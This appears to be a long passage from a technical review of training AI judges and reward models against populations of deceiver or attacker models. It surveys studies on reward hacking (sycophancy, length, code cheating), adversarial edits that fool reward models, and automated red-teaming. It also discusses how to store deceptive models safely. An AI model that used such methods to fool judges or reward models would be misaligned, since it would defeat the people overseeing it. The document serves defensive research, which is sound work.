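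Beigi and colleagues also tested whether an Auditor trained on one kind of exploitation could detect another. They measured the probability that it ranked a genuine response above an exploitative one, where 0.5 is chance. Auditors scored 0.79 to 0.84 on the kind they had trained on. Their training transferred well between sycophancy and length (0.75 to 0.77), but only weakly between either of these and cheating on code (0.55 to 0.62).

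Even weak detection reduced exploitation in the second stage. Training with an Auditor that had seen only sycophancy lowered cheating on code from 61.3% to 48.2%, while an Auditor trained on code lowered it to 19.6%. An Auditor trained on all three kinds of attack came close to the specialist on each, with 21.4% on code. This is a good sign for leagues, because the Auditor lost little accuracy on any one kind of attack when it was trained on more of them.

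Beigi and colleagues tested the Auditor on different tasks but did not report a test against a separately trained Hacker, which would have shown whether the Auditor had learned this Hacker's habits. Freezing the Auditor for the second stage is also a risk. They argue that it has already faced a Hacker trained to evade it, and that ordinary training applies milder pressure. That is plausible for a short run, but less so for a long one or for a more capable model. The method also needs access to the reward model's activations, and it can miss bad responses whose activations resemble those of preferred responses.

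### Which parts exist

Researchers have built most parts of a judge league, but in separate systems and often for tasks other than judging truth.

| Part | Closest existing system | Main difference from a judge league |
|---|---|---|
| Judge trained on past deceivers | Kirchner and colleagues | Fixed shares, regardless of difficulty |
| Honest arguers | Kirchner and colleagues; Kim and Lee | None |
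| Deceivers trained on the current judge | Bukharin and colleagues | Judges quality, not truth |
| Past attacks weighted by difficulty | Beigi and colleagues | Stores responses, not deceivers |
| Several deceivers at once | Pahwa and colleagues | Judges software security |
| Deceivers trained on past judges | *CoER* | Defends an agent, not a judge |
| Simulated future opponents | None of these systems | |

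Bukharin and colleagues built the closest equivalent to a main exploiter. They trained an attacker to write responses that the target reward model scored highly and a second reward model scored very low, and treated the disagreement as a sign of poor quality. In human evaluations, 79% to 100% of its attacks succeeded against three leading reward models. They then added the attacks to the training data, retrained their own reward model from scratch and attacked again. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked. As with AlphaStar's exploiters, this may mean that the target had become robust or that the attacker was too weak. The method also misses any bad response that both reward models score highly.

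Extra information can make a weak exploiter more effective. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) describes a loop in which one model attacks the automatic checker that scores an agent's work, and another repairs the checker. The attacker can read the checker's code, so it can target particular defects. In a judge league, the equivalent would be to show the deceiver the judge's reasoning as well as its score.

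Pahwa and colleagues train the most complete population, with four attackers and four judges learning together. Every 50 rounds, they replace the weakest model on each side, scored on both its results and how much it differs from its peers. On four applications the judges had never seen, the best judge was right 64.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A judge from a single co-trained pair reached 61.4%, and one trained against a frozen attacker reached 60.8%.

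Only part of the 3.4-point gain over the single pair came from having more opponents. Pahwa and colleagues also changed how they assigned credit, by comparing each model with a peer that had faced the same task and opponents. Without that comparison, the population's judge reached 62.5%, just 1.1 points above the single pair. Their labels were also unusually reliable, because they had a test that most questions of truth lack. They ran every change in an isolated container and counted it as flawed only if a real attack on it worked.

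Judges of truth most clearly lack a league exploiter. *CoER* trains attackers against saved defenders, but Kirchner and colleagues trained each sneaky prover against the judge from a single round. They had judges from several rounds, so they could have trained one more sneaky prover against all of them together. Any wrong solution it found that every judge accepted would have revealed an error that survived all the retraining.

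## How many deceivers does a judge need, and how different must they be?

None of the judge experiments described so far varied only the number of deceivers. The clearest test comes from robot control, where Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, trained simulated robots to move while adversaries disturbed them. Using three adversaries instead of one helped one type of robot a lot and another very little. Studies of judges and of fake-image detectors suggest that differences between opponents matter more than their number.

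### Zero, one, three or five adversaries

Vinitsky and colleagues illustrate the problem with a robot that learns to walk east while an adversary creates a side wind. If the wind always comes from the north, the robot learns to push against it and may become unstable once the wind stops. A judge that learns to recognize one deceiver by its closing phrase has the same weakness. With several adversaries, the wind can come from either side, so the robot has to learn a gait that handles both.

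In the experiments, an adversary added its own commands to the robot's, at up to a quarter of the robot's maximum strength. Each training episode used one randomly chosen adversary, whose reward was the negative of the robot's. The adversaries were not rewarded for differing from one another. Vinitsky and colleagues relied on different random starting weights and the noise in training to make them diverge. The total amount of experience stayed the same however many adversaries there were.

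Vinitsky and colleagues repeated the training from different random starting points, then swapped adversaries between runs. Robots trained with one adversary did well against it but very badly against those from other runs. Robots trained with three generally did well against all the adversaries. The adversaries in groups of three may just have been weaker, which would produce the same pattern, so the researchers also changed the friction on different parts of the robots' bodies, a disturbance the adversaries probably could not imitate. The table gives the average reward over eight such tests and ten training runs.

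| Robot | No adversary | One | Three | Five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (one leg) | 472 | 913 | 1,598 | 1,565 |
| Half-Cheetah (two legs) | 5,592 | 5,664 | 6,046 | 6,406 |
| Ant (four legs) | 2,908 | 3,206 | 3,272 | 3,203 |

Training against three adversaries instead of one raised Hopper's reward by 75%, Half-Cheetah's by 7% and Ant's by 2%. Vinitsky and colleagues expect all the adversaries to turn out alike if a robot has only one way to fail, which might explain Ant's small gain.

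Training against a single adversary can even be slightly worse than training against none. In another set of Hopper tests, which varied the robot's mass and overall friction, the average reward was 1,182 after training without an adversary, 1,094 with one and 2,039 with three.

For Hopper, the researchers tried up to eleven adversaries. Robustness peaked at three and then roughly declined. They suspect, but did not confirm, that with a fixed amount of experience, each extra adversary leaves less training for the others, so the robot practises against half-trained opponents. If they are right, the best number depends on the training budget, and a larger budget would support more adversaries.

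### When does another deceiver change the judge?

We can extend the earlier example of a judge that relies on a closing phrase to several deceivers. Suppose each deceiver has its own style mark, which appears in 99% of its false answers, and the deceivers write equal shares of the false answers. The judge has room to learn nine marks, and 1% of true answers contain one of them. It can also learn to check the reasoning, which gives the right verdict 80% of the time. The table shows how much the check would lower the judge's training loss once the judge has learned as many marks as it can. The last column shows how well a judge that uses both the marks and the check would do against a new deceiver with an unfamiliar mark.

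| Deceivers in training | Share whose marks the judge knows | Loss reduction from adding the check | New deceiver's false answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 9 | 100% | 0.008 | 1% |
| 10 | 90% | 0.044 | 1% |
| 12 | 75% | 0.085 | 80% |
| 18 | 50% | 0.13 | 80% |

Nine deceivers are no better than one here, because the judge memorizes all nine marks. A tenth makes the reasoning check about five times as valuable in training but doesn't change the verdicts. Most false answers still contain a known mark, so an answer without one is probably true even if it fails the check. The verdicts change only when about a quarter of the false answers contain no known mark, which happens with the twelfth deceiver. A large language model can probably learn far more than nine marks, so a real judge might need many more deceivers before its verdicts change.

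Marks can also lose their value when a deceiver writes both true and false answers in the same style, as Pahwa and colleagues' attackers do with software changes, because the same marks then appear on both. This keeps the judge from relying on habits that a model shows all the time, but not on habits that it shows only when it is deceiving. For those, the judge still needs deceivers that differ.

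### Judges facing unfamiliar writers

*On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured how well judges evaluate answers from models not represented in their training data. Each judge saw two answers to an Olympiad-style mathematics problem and had to pick the correct one. Both answers came from the same model, so recognizing the model didn't help. One training set contained answers from four older models, which solved 17% to 26% of the problems, and the other contained answers from five newer models, which solved 42% to 50%.

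Singh and colleagues tested nine combinations of judge model and training method. In all nine, judges trained on older models' answers were less accurate on newer models' answers, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. Part of this drop may occur because stronger models' mistakes can be harder to spot, rather than because the newer models are unfamiliar. A better comparison tests both kinds of judge on the same newer answers. There, judges trained on newer models were 0.3 to 7.6 points more accurate than those trained on older ones.

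The reverse change did less harm. On the older models' answers, judges trained on newer models did between 3.3 points worse and 2.1 points better than judges trained on the older ones. This suggests that practice against strong writers carries over to weak ones better than practice against weak writers carries over to strong ones, so a small pool of deceivers should probably favour the strong ones. Training on both in turn also helped. When Singh and colleagues continued training three judges on newer models after training them on older ones, the gap in accuracy between older and newer answers shrank from 5.5, 1.6 and 3.2 points to 2.9, 0.4 and 0.8.

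Judges were also usually less accurate on new questions than on new answers to questions they had trained on, by up to 10.2 points. Training against many deceivers would not fix this weakness if they all answered the same questions.

None of these models was trying to deceive the judge. A deceiver that trains against a judge is rewarded for finding the judge's mistakes, so an unfamiliar deceiver would probably cause larger drops.

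### Reward models facing several kinds of attack

Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, varied the kinds of attack used to train a reward model. In three of their test attacks, a search program edited a bad response until the reward model scored it above a good one or the program reached 512 steps. One of these attacks made crude changes such as typos and swapped words, another replaced words using the reward model's gradients, and the third used replacements suggested by a language model. A fourth attack inserted an unrelated sentence into a good response and succeeded if the score rose. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded.

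| Attacks used in training | Crude edits | Gradient-guided edits | Language-model edits | Inserted sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.3% | 95.3% | 99.3% | 2.33% |
| Crude edits | 67.0% | 88.0% | 96.0% | 1.79% |
| Gradient-guided edits | 73.7% | 68.3% | 97.0% | 2.04% |
| Inserted sentences | 85.0% | 92.0% | 97.7% | 0.03% |
| Combination | 62.7% | 64.7% | 97.0% | 0.03% |

The combined training included all three kinds of attack, as well as small disturbances to the model's internal representation of words. It matched or beat the specialized training against every attack it included. It left out language-model edits, which still succeeded 97% of the time, though these attacks took an average of 83 edits, up from 49. Tamber and colleagues gave the attacker a large budget so that such differences would show, and an attacker with a smaller budget would have failed more often. Even so,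 the combined training protected the reward model much better against the attacks it included than against the one it left out.

Training a model on some attacks can also make it more vulnerable to others. Tamber and colleagues ran the same tests on rerankers, which sort search results by relevance. Training a reranker on inserted sentences raised the success rate of crude edits from 94.2% to 96.2%.

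The combined training also helped in ordinary use. Tamber and colleagues trained one language model with rewards from the hardened reward model and another with rewards from the original. When Gemini 3 Flash compared their answers, it chose the first model's 46.3% of the time and the second's 42.6%, and the rest were ties.

### Detectors trained on thousands of generators

Researchers have tested far more opponents with detectors of AI-generated images. A detector's task is easier than that of a judge of truth in one respect, because a detector should look for any trace that every image generator leaves behind. A judge that relied on a tell shared by every deceiver would fail on honest answers with that tell and on falsehoods without it. Results from detectors may therefore make large numbers of opponents look more useful than they would be for judges.

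*Community Forensics* (Park and Owens, 2024) trained detectors on images from 3 to 3,333 generators, using 100,000 training images in total each time. Detection of images from other generators improved steadily up to about 1,000 training generators and then began to level off. The training generators were all of one broad type, and many were variants of a single model, Stable Diffusion, but adding more of them also improved detection of images from other types of generator.

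Park and Owens tested detectors on images from commercial products. A detector trained on 19 hand-picked generators with varied designs did about as well as one trained on 4,763 generators all of one type, even though it had fewer than half as many images to learn from. Training on both sets worked best, so the large set added something the small one lacked. Their best detector was right 89.2% of the time on unfamiliar generators, which they consider not accurate enough for many critical uses.

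More data from a single source can even hurt performance. *Venus-DeFakerOne*, a 2026 paper on detecting fake and edited images, reports that adding 14 million deepfake samples from one dataset lowered the detector's score on deepfakes by 4.9%. It concludes that the balance between kinds of data matters more than the amount.

Variety among genuine examples may be just as useful. *The Alpha Blending Hypothesis* (2026) describes a detector trained on 25,000 real images from varied sources and artificial fakes made from them. It never saw an actual deepfake in training, but it ranked a fake as more suspicious than a real image 91.3% of the time on average. The equivalent for a judge would be to vary the honest arguers as well as the deceivers.

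### Measuring how different the deceivers are

Since a pool of a hundred deceivers may contain only a few distinct styles, researchers need a better measure than the number of models. A simple one is the effective number of styles. If style i makes up a share pᵢ of the answers, the effective number is

exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ).

Five equally common styles give an effective number of 5. If one style makes up 90% of the answers and four others make up 2.5% each, the effective number is 1.6. This measure depends on how someone sorts the answers into styles, and it doesn't distinguish harmless differences in style from those that fool the judge.

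David Balduzzi and colleagues proposed a measure in 2019 that depends on results instead. It applies to symmetric zero-sum games, in which both players choose from the same strategies. Let aᵢⱼ be what strategy i wins on average against strategy j, and let pᵢ be the probability of strategy i in the equilibrium of the game between members of the population. The effective diversity is

Σᵢⱼ pᵢ pⱼ max(aᵢⱼ, 0).

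On this measure, a rock-paper-scissors population with only rock scores 0. A population with rock and paper also scores 0, because the equilibrium is to always play paper. A population with all three moves scores 1/3, and adding a hundred more copies of rock doesn't change the score. The measure therefore ignores duplicates and strategies that are never worth playing. It would need adapting for judges and deceivers, because they choose from different strategies.

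Determinant-based measures handle two different sides more easily. They describe each deceiver by a list of numbers, such as how often it fools each judge in a test panel. In the earlier game with three styles, the padded deceiver fools the three judge policies 0%, 50% and 100% of the time. The terse one fools them 100%, 0% and 50% of the time, and the jargon one 50%, 100% and 0%. Each list is an arrow in space, and the cosine of the angle between any two of these arrows is 0.4. The determinant of the table of cosines is

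(1 − 0.4)² × (1 + 2 × 0.4) = 0.65.

The determinant equals the squared volume of the box spanned by the arrows, each scaled to length 1, so it grows as the deceivers point in more distinct directions. If the jargon deceiver were replaced by a near-copy of the padded one, with a cosine of 0.99 between the two, the determinant would fall to 0.02. An exact copy would make it zero however varied the other deceivers were, which is a drawback in large populations. Some variants avoid this by adding up the contributions of separate directions.

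The result also depends on the panel. Two deceivers with different tells may look identical to judges that notice neither tell. A good panel would therefore include judges that have each trained against only one deceiver. This would produce a cross-play matrix much like the one Vinitsky and colleagues made when they swapped adversaries between runs.

### How large must a population be to stop a judge from cycling?

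Wojciech Czarnecki and colleagues addressed this question for games in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020). They sort strategies into layers by strength, and strategies in the same layer beat one another in loops. If a population contains every strategy in a layer, a learner that beats the whole population must come from a higher layer, because no strategy within the layer beats all the others. If some strategies are missing, the learner can win just by switching to another strategy in the same layer. The population therefore has to be large enough to cover a whole layer. They found that the layers in real games tend to contain the most strategies at middling skill and fewer at the top.

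In the three-style game, a judge can do well against any two styles without checking the reasoning, but not against all three at once. The same target is hard to apply to language, because there may be thousands of deceptive styles at any level of skill and the judge only has to improve against the ones in the population, for instance by looking for a telltale sign they share.

### Deceivers that drift towards the same style

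A varied population of deceivers may not stay varied, because reinforcement learning tends to concentrate on whatever earns reward. The best evidence comes from automated red-teaming, in which an attacker model tries to get harmful responses from a defender model. Unlike a judge, the defender decides whether to comply with a request rather than whether an answer is true, but the attacker has the same incentives as a deceiver.

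In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) trained attackers and defenders together in three separate runs. At each test, the attacker wrote eight attacks for each of 26 goals. Tava used a language model to turn each attack into a list of numbers, then measured the average distance between attacks with the same goal. By the end of the three runs, the average distance had fallen to between 61% and 63% of its original value, while the success rate of the attackers' first attempts had risen from at most 4% to between 58% and 85%.

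Part of the loss came from longer attacks, which score as more similar to one another. Among attacks of similar length, the attackers kept 68% to 72% of their spread. The decline was also slow to appear. In two runs the spread rose well above its starting level during the early updates, so a shorter experiment might have reported a gain in diversity.

Tava sorted the successful attacks into seven families. The same family was the most common at the end of every run, with 79%, 63% and 32% of the successes. The effective number of families fell to about 2 in the first run but stayed between 3.5 and 4.4 in the third. This suggests that chance alone may not make the members of a population differ enough. Vinitsky and colleagues relied on chance, but their adversaries started from random weights, whereas language-model deceivers usually start from the same trained model and may all find the same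 attack.

Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) saw the same narrowing in *Learning to Attack and Defend* and tested two remedies. Both are meant to keep the attacker's choice of words from becoming too predictable. One adds a bonus for randomness to the training objective, and the other rebalances each update so that randomness stays about constant. The researchers compared three attackers after 200 steps of training against a fixed defender.

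| Remedy | Randomness of word choice | Distance between attacks | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.02 | 0.30 | 83.9% |
| Randomness bonus | 1.60 | 0.34 | 73.4% |
| Rebalanced updates | 1.17 | 0.30 | 83.8% |

The bonus slightly increased the distance between attacks but made the attacker less successful. When Bullwinkel and colleagues read the attacks, they found that the extra variety was mostly in the phrasing, while the basic strategy stayed the same. A bonus 50% larger made the attacker's text incoherent. Rebalancing changed almost nothing. They conclude that the reward itself causes the narrowing, because once one approach works reliably, the attacker gains nothing by looking for another.

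The narrowing may have limited what their defenders learned. Training with their stronger attacker cut the success rate of one standard set of attacks from 18.8% to 4.7%. For attacks in a very different style, the rate fell only from 39.3% to 24.0%. Bullwinkel and colleagues suspect that the attacker's narrow range explains the difference. They also stopped training once the attacker's reward levelled off, because continuing risked fitting the defender to that attacker's few strategies.

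### Does a moving opponent keep deceivers varied?

Co-training the attacker and defender might counteract the narrowing, since the attacker has to change its approach when the defender learns to block it. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), one model learned to play both roles, and a second attacker trained against a fixed defender for comparison. Against the fixed defender, 86.3% of attacks used the same tactic. With co-training, no tactic made up more than 30% of attacks, and the effective number of tactics rose from 1.9 to 4.6.

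Tava's attackers narrowed their range of attacks even though their defenders kept learning. The defenders may have learned too slowly. The typical success rate of attacks against the current defender rose from 4% to 40% during training, so the attackers had little incentive to change their approach. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the defender improved steadily and the attacker's success declined. If this explanation is right, a judge has to learn to detect a deceiver's main trick before the deceiver will look for new ones.

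The two experiments differed in other ways too. Liu and colleagues' attacker rewrote thousands of different starting requests. Half of these were harmless, and the attacker could also earn reward by getting the defender to refuse them. The attacker also reasoned privately before writing each attack. Without this reasoning, co-training produced even less varied attacks than training against the fixed defender, so a changing defender is not enough on its own to make attacks varied.

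A more direct remedy is to reward deceivers for using new strategies. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest this, and note that in 2024 Beutel and colleagues used a reward for diversity to train an attacker whose attacks were both varied and effective. The reward would have to measure differences in strategy, or the deceiver could collect it by rephrasing the same trick. Bullwinkel and colleagues also propose giving the attacker several different sets of instructions during training, and adding attacks from outside sources in case the attacker's own remain too similar. They have not tested these ideas.

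Giving each deceiver separate instructions would resemble the way Huang and colleagues assigned strategies to exploiters in their StarCraft II league. In a judge league, each deceiver could specialize in one kind of error, such as a faulty calculation, a hidden assumption or a misused quotation. The deceivers' answers would then differ in their errors as well as their style, which would make it harder for the judge to succeed by recognizing style.

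## What do opponent pools and leagues cost?

Each extra deceiver requires computing time and trusted labels, and a developer who keeps it must keep it secure. A judge that has trained against many deceivers may also reject honest answers more often. The best figures on computing time come from video games, while the evidence on labels and false rejections comes from judges and automatic checkers.

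### AlphaStar's computing bill

Vinyals and colleagues trained the league's 12 agents for 44 days, using 32 tensor processing units (TPUs, Google's hardware for neural networks) per agent, or about 16,900 TPU-days in total (12 × 32 × 44). About 50,000 ordinary processor cores ran 192,000 games at a time. The league created almost 900 players, so each saved player took an average of about 19 TPU-days.

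Nine of AlphaStar's 12 agents were exploiters, so three quarters of the TPU time went to agents used only to improve the other three. That share may be a better guide for a judge league than the total TPU time, because a judge league has no video game to simulate and its models would probably be much larger than AlphaStar's network, which had 139 million weights.

### A league with much less computing

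In *TStarBot-X*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2020) rebuilt AlphaStar's league at Tencent with 144 graphics processors. Their system processed training data at 1/30 of AlphaStar's rate and generated new data at 1/73 of its rate. They also reduced the task from three races and four maps to one of each.

Their first version had one main agent, two main exploiters and two league exploiters. The main agent kept improving, but in several runs it settled on one of two early attacks within a few days. The whole league used only a few kinds of units.

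The exploiters were the main problem for Han and colleagues. An AlphaStar main exploiter trained for about a day before it was reset to the network that imitates humans. Han and colleagues would have needed more than ten days for the same number of steps, so the pool would have gained very few players. When they shortened the training, the exploiters could hardly catch up with a main agent that never reset, and the gap widened over time. The team's imitation network was also weaker than AlphaStar's, so each reset put an exploiter further behind.

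They made four changes:

- They tuned six copies of the imitation network on human games that featured a particular unit or strategy, and started some exploiters from these copies.
- Instead of always resetting, an exploiter could continue from an earlier one that still won 20% to 50% of its games against the main agent.
- Hand-written rules taught the main agent a few basic responses, such as preparing anti-air units after seeing enemy aircraft.
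- A penalty kept the main agent close to its own version from about 12 hours earlier.

In week-long comparisons, the new exploiters used a much wider range of units, and the main agents that trained against them became stronger. Adding the penalty brought another large improvement. After 57 days, the main agent won 35 of 36 games against four highly ranked players, though two of those players were not playing their usual race. These few games don't show how the agent would do against opponents who had time to study it.

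A judge league on a small budget could fail in the same way, because its deceivers might be too weak to find the judge's errors. Han and colleagues partly made up for their limited compute with human knowledge. A judge's developers could do the same by supplying examples of different kinds of error.

### Splitting a fixed budget

As an invented example, suppose a developer has enough compute to train deceivers for 24,000 steps in total. Each deceiver needs 2,000 steps to learn to write plausible wrong answers and another 5,000 to find a weakness in the judge.

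| Deceivers | Steps each | Total spent on basic skills | Left for finding weaknesses, each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24,000 | 2,000 | 22,000 |
| 3 | 8,000 | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| 6 | 4,000 | 12,000 | 2,000 |
| 12 | 2,000 | 24,000 | 0 |

When deceivers share a fixed amount of training time, three can each find a weakness in the judge, but six find none, because each has less time to train and more of the total goes to learning the same basic skills. Vinitsky and colleagues suspected that something similar explained why their results peaked at three adversaries.

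*NeuPL* (Liu, Marris and colleagues, 2022) describes the same two problems in games. With a limited budget, researchers have to stop training each new opponent early, which fills the pool with undertrained opponents. Knowing when to stop is also hard, because an opponent that has stopped improving may only be stuck temporarily.

### The cost of a full payoff table

Methods such as policy-space response oracles choose opponents from a table of every judge's results against every deceiver. With 10 judges, 10 deceivers and 500 labelled items per pair, the table requires

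10 × 10 × 500 = 50,000 verdicts.

At 2,000 tokens of reading and writing per verdict, 50,000 verdicts take 100 million tokens. If all the judges score the same 500 answers from each of the ten deceivers, only 5,000 answers need labels. In a debate where the deceiver responds to the judge's questions, each judge-deceiver pair produces its own answers, so all 50,000 may need labels.

| Pool sizes | Verdicts | Labels if judges share answers |
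|---|---|---|
| 10 judges, 10 deceivers | 50,000 | 5,000 |
| 11 judges, 11 deceivers | 60,500 | 5,500 |
| 20 judges, 20 deceivers | 200,000 | 10,000 |
| 100 judges, 100 deceivers | 5,000,000 | 50,000 |

Doubling both pools quadruples the verdicts but only doubles the labels. Saved models don't change, so old verdicts stay valid and each new model adds only one row or column to the table of verdicts.

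Five hundred items give only moderate precision. If a deceiver fools a judge 20% of the time, the estimate of that rate has a standard error of 1.8 percentage points, and halving that error would take four times as many items. The table also needs results on honest answers, which require more verdicts and labels.

Han and colleagues tested half of the 583 saved agents in their league against one another, with 100 games per pair. This took about 4 million games, compared with 25.7 million for training. Testing all 583 this way would have taken about 17 million.

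*Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2022) avoids the separate test games by estimating their results during training. On two small poker games, the method reached similar exploitability in a fiftieth of the time and with a tenth of the data. A judge's developers may still want the full table of results, since it shows which deceivers fool which judges.

### Trusted labels

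Expert labels may cost more than computing. If checking an answer takes ten minutes, 5,000 labels take 833 hours, and 50,000 take more than four years of full-time work. Co-training also needs new labels every round, because the deceiver's answers change.

Automatic checks against a known solution are much cheaper, but they also make mistakes. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of the checkers that supply rewards for language models. In one audit of 226,000 rejected answers, 38.5% were correct, and most of the errors came from differences in language, format or notation.

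A deceiver could exploit such errors. Suppose the checker labels a correct answer false because it uses unusual notation. If the judge accepts the answer, the deceiver earns reward and learns to write more answers like it. The judge then trains on the wrong label and learns to reject correct answers in that notation. Gupta and Joshi conclude that errors a model can learn to trigger do more harm than random ones, which mostly slow learning.

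Occasional trusted checks may not be enough. In one experiment, researchers alternated between a flawed checker and a fully trusted one. Using the trusted checker every ten steps rescued runs that would otherwise have stalled, but preventing a complete collapse required using it every two steps. Choosing which problems to label can reduce the number of labels needed. In a study of models that learned from their own most common answers, labeling 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers chose those problems deliberately, but not when they picked them at random.

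### Time spent on deceivers the judge already catches

Suppose a judge trains on 10,000 false answers, drawn equally from ten deceivers. Eight of them fool it 1% of the time, and the other two fool it 30% of the time. The first eight supply 8,000 answers and cause 80 mistakes, while the other two supply 2,000 and cause 600. So 80% of the false answers produce only about 12% of the mistakes.

That practice still helps the judge remember old tricks, but it slows progress on new ones. This may be why AlphaStar's main agents were weaker when they trained on all past players equally.

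The league could instead test the judge on a few old answers from each deceiver and bring back only the deceivers that fool it again. These tests also take compute. Vinyals and colleagues ran extra games on separate machines to keep their win-rate estimates current. Testing a judge should take less compute, because the judge can score stored answers that already have labels.

### More rejections of honest answers

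The next example uses invented error rates for a judge before and after training against many deceivers. In deployment, the judge receives 10,000 answers, 500 of which are false.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| False answers accepted | 100 of 500 (20%) | 25 of 500 (5%) |
| Honest answers rejected | 475 of 9,500 (5%) | 1,140 of 9,500 (12%) |
| Accuracy in use | 94.3% | 88.4% |
| Accuracy when half the answers are false | 87.5% | 91.5% |

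The trained judge blocks 75 more false answers but rejects 665 more honest ones, or about nine for each additional false answer it blocks. The judge's accuracy rises on training data with equal numbers of true and false answers, so measuring accuracy on that data would not reveal the additional rejections.

Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how developers use the judge. If it decides which answers reach users, nine lost answers per falsehood may be too many. If it supplies rewards, the trained judge may be better. Theory for random errors predicts that the speed of learning is proportional to

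J = 1 − (share of false answers accepted) − (share of true answers rejected).

J rises from 0.75 to 0.83 in this example. Gupta and Joshi also report that, for the same J, accepting false answers does more damage than rejecting true ones. But rejections that follow a pattern can distort what the model learns. In one experiment, a checker rejected correct answers written in English, and the model learned to answer in Chinese.

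A low rate of false acceptance can come with many false rejections. Gupta and Joshi cite a reward model for mathematics that accepted only 2.0% of incorrect responses but rejected 39.2% of correct ones, though they don't link this to training against deceivers. The direct evidence on such training is mixed. Rejections by Chen and colleagues' critic rose and then fell on one benchmark, and using a pool of opponents made little difference to the number of legitimate tasks completed under Man and colleagues' guardrail.

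*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found that judges accepted wrong answers because they checked too little, often testing a proposed rule only on the examples its proposer had chosen. They rejected correct answers after a lot of reasoning, for instance by working out a slightly wrong rule of their own. Training a judge to look harder for faults might therefore reduce the first kind of error and increase the second. However, false acceptances were the more common error for every pair of models tested.

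One remedy is to check rejected answers again. Gupta and Joshi describe a system that sends only the answers rejected by a rule-based checker to a small language model. Training with the resulting rewards improved results by 2.6 to 2.8 points and took 6% more time per step. But nobody reported how often the small model accepted wrong answers, and a deceiver could learn to target that model.

### Producing and keeping skilled deceivers

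A league deliberately trains models to write convincing falsehoods, and the better it works, the more dangerous those models become. Someone who stole a deceiver that can fool the current judge could use it to attack any system that relies on that judge. The theft of a league exploiter would be worse, because it can fool many judges. Keeping hundreds of checkpoints also means that more models could be stolen, and makes it more likely that someone will deploy the wrong one by accident.

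Training the honest and deceptive roles in one model, as Kirchner and colleagues did, saves memory but puts the ability to deceive in the same weights as the useful skill. With separate weights, developers could delete the deceptive model after training.

Deceptive outputs can also do harm if they end up in another model's training data. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which researchers first trained six models on problem-solving examples, only 1.2% of which contained cheating. During later reinforcement learning, two of these models began cheating within 100 steps and their true performance collapsed. Of eight models without that earlier training, two also learned to cheat, but their performance only levelled off. Filtering out examples that failed a trusted check removed the inherited cheating. For the same reason, a league would need to label its deceptive outputs clearly and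 store them separately.

These risks depend on what the deceiver can do. A model that writes wrong solutions to school mathematics problems is much less dangerous than one that can argue for false medical claims or hide flaws in software. Developers can limit the damage by confining deceivers to narrow tasks and denying them tools. But a judge for dangerous subjects may need practice on those subjects, so these restrictions also limit what it can learn from the league.

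### Keeping answers instead of models

The simplest way to save storage is to keep each deceiver's labelled answers and delete its weights, since Kirchner and colleagues' judges already train on stored solutions. Ten thousand answers of 3 kilobytes each take up 30 megabytes, while a model with 7 billion weights takes up about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. The judge can train on the answers again at no extra labelling cost, and nobody can steal the weights once they are deleted.

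The drawback of storing a deceiver's answers and deleting the deceiver is that it can no longer answer new questions, respond to a judge in a debate or train further against a later judge. The judge may also memorize the stored answers. McAleer, Fox and colleagues (2020) warn in *Pipeline PSRO* that a store of past moves can become prohibitively large in complex games. This is less of a problem for a judge that reads one short answer at a time.

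### Sharing weights between opponents

Another option is to keep one large model frozen and give each opponent an adapter, a small set of extra weights that changes the model's behaviour. In *PopuLoRA*, Creus Castanyer, Bradway and colleagues (2026) trained populations of adapters on a shared model with 7 billion weights. Half of the adapters set programming problems and the other half solved them. Each adapter took up only tens of megabytes.

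| Adapters | Training time | Compared with one adapter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 hours | 1.00 |
| 8 | 80 hours | 1.31 |
| 16 | 110 hours | 1.81 |

These times are for 200 training steps on the same eight graphics processors, estimated from the typical time per step. The total work grew in proportion to the number of adapters, but the time grew more slowly because the shared model could process requests for all the adapters together. A developer whose hardware was already fully used might save less time.

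Adapters on one base model may also share its patterns, so a judge could learn to rely on one that is common to all of them. Creus Castanyer and colleagues add variety by replacing the weakest quarter of each group every ten steps with altered or combined copies of stronger adapters. The replacement takes seconds, but they note that new behaviour still has to come from further training. A program checked every solution in their experiment, so they avoided the cost of the labels needed to train a judge of truth.

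Liu, Marris and colleagues put the whole population into one network. The network receives a description of the opponents it should beat and plays the matching strategy. The strategies share basic skills, and all of them keep training, so the pool doesn't fill up with half-trained opponents. In a game based on rock-paper-scissors, where players explore a map to collect their moves, a network with eight strategies beat populations of eight separately trained agents, even when those agents had twice as many updates. Allowing more than eight strategies added little.

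Sharing one network across strategies has two drawbacks. If the network misses a weakness in the judge, all its strategies may miss it. Training on a new strategy can also change the old ones. *Neural Population Learning beyond Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2024) reduces this drift by penalizing changes from a saved copy of the old behaviour. The original method assumes both players choose from the same strategies, so a judge league would need an extension like the one in this paper.

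### Training opponents in parallel

Policy-space response oracles normally finish training one policy before starting the next. McAleer and colleagues train a queue of policies at once. The first policy in the queue trains against an equilibrium mixture of the finished policies. Each later policy trains against a mixture that also includes the unfinished policies ahead of it. When the first policy stops improving, it joins the finished policies, and the next one, already partly trained, takes its place.

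In Leduc poker, three parallel workers reached a given level of exploitability almost twice as fast as three workers that all trained against the same finished policies. The method keeps the original convergence guarantee because each policy trains against fixed opponents before it joins the pool.

Training policies in parallel saves time but may not reduce the total compute. McAleer and colleagues expect that doubling the number of workers will make training less than twice as fast, because the later policies train against opponents that are still changing. Liu, Marris and colleagues add that each policy still learns the basic skills separately. A league of judges trained in parallel would also need its labels sooner.

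### The Minimax Exploiter

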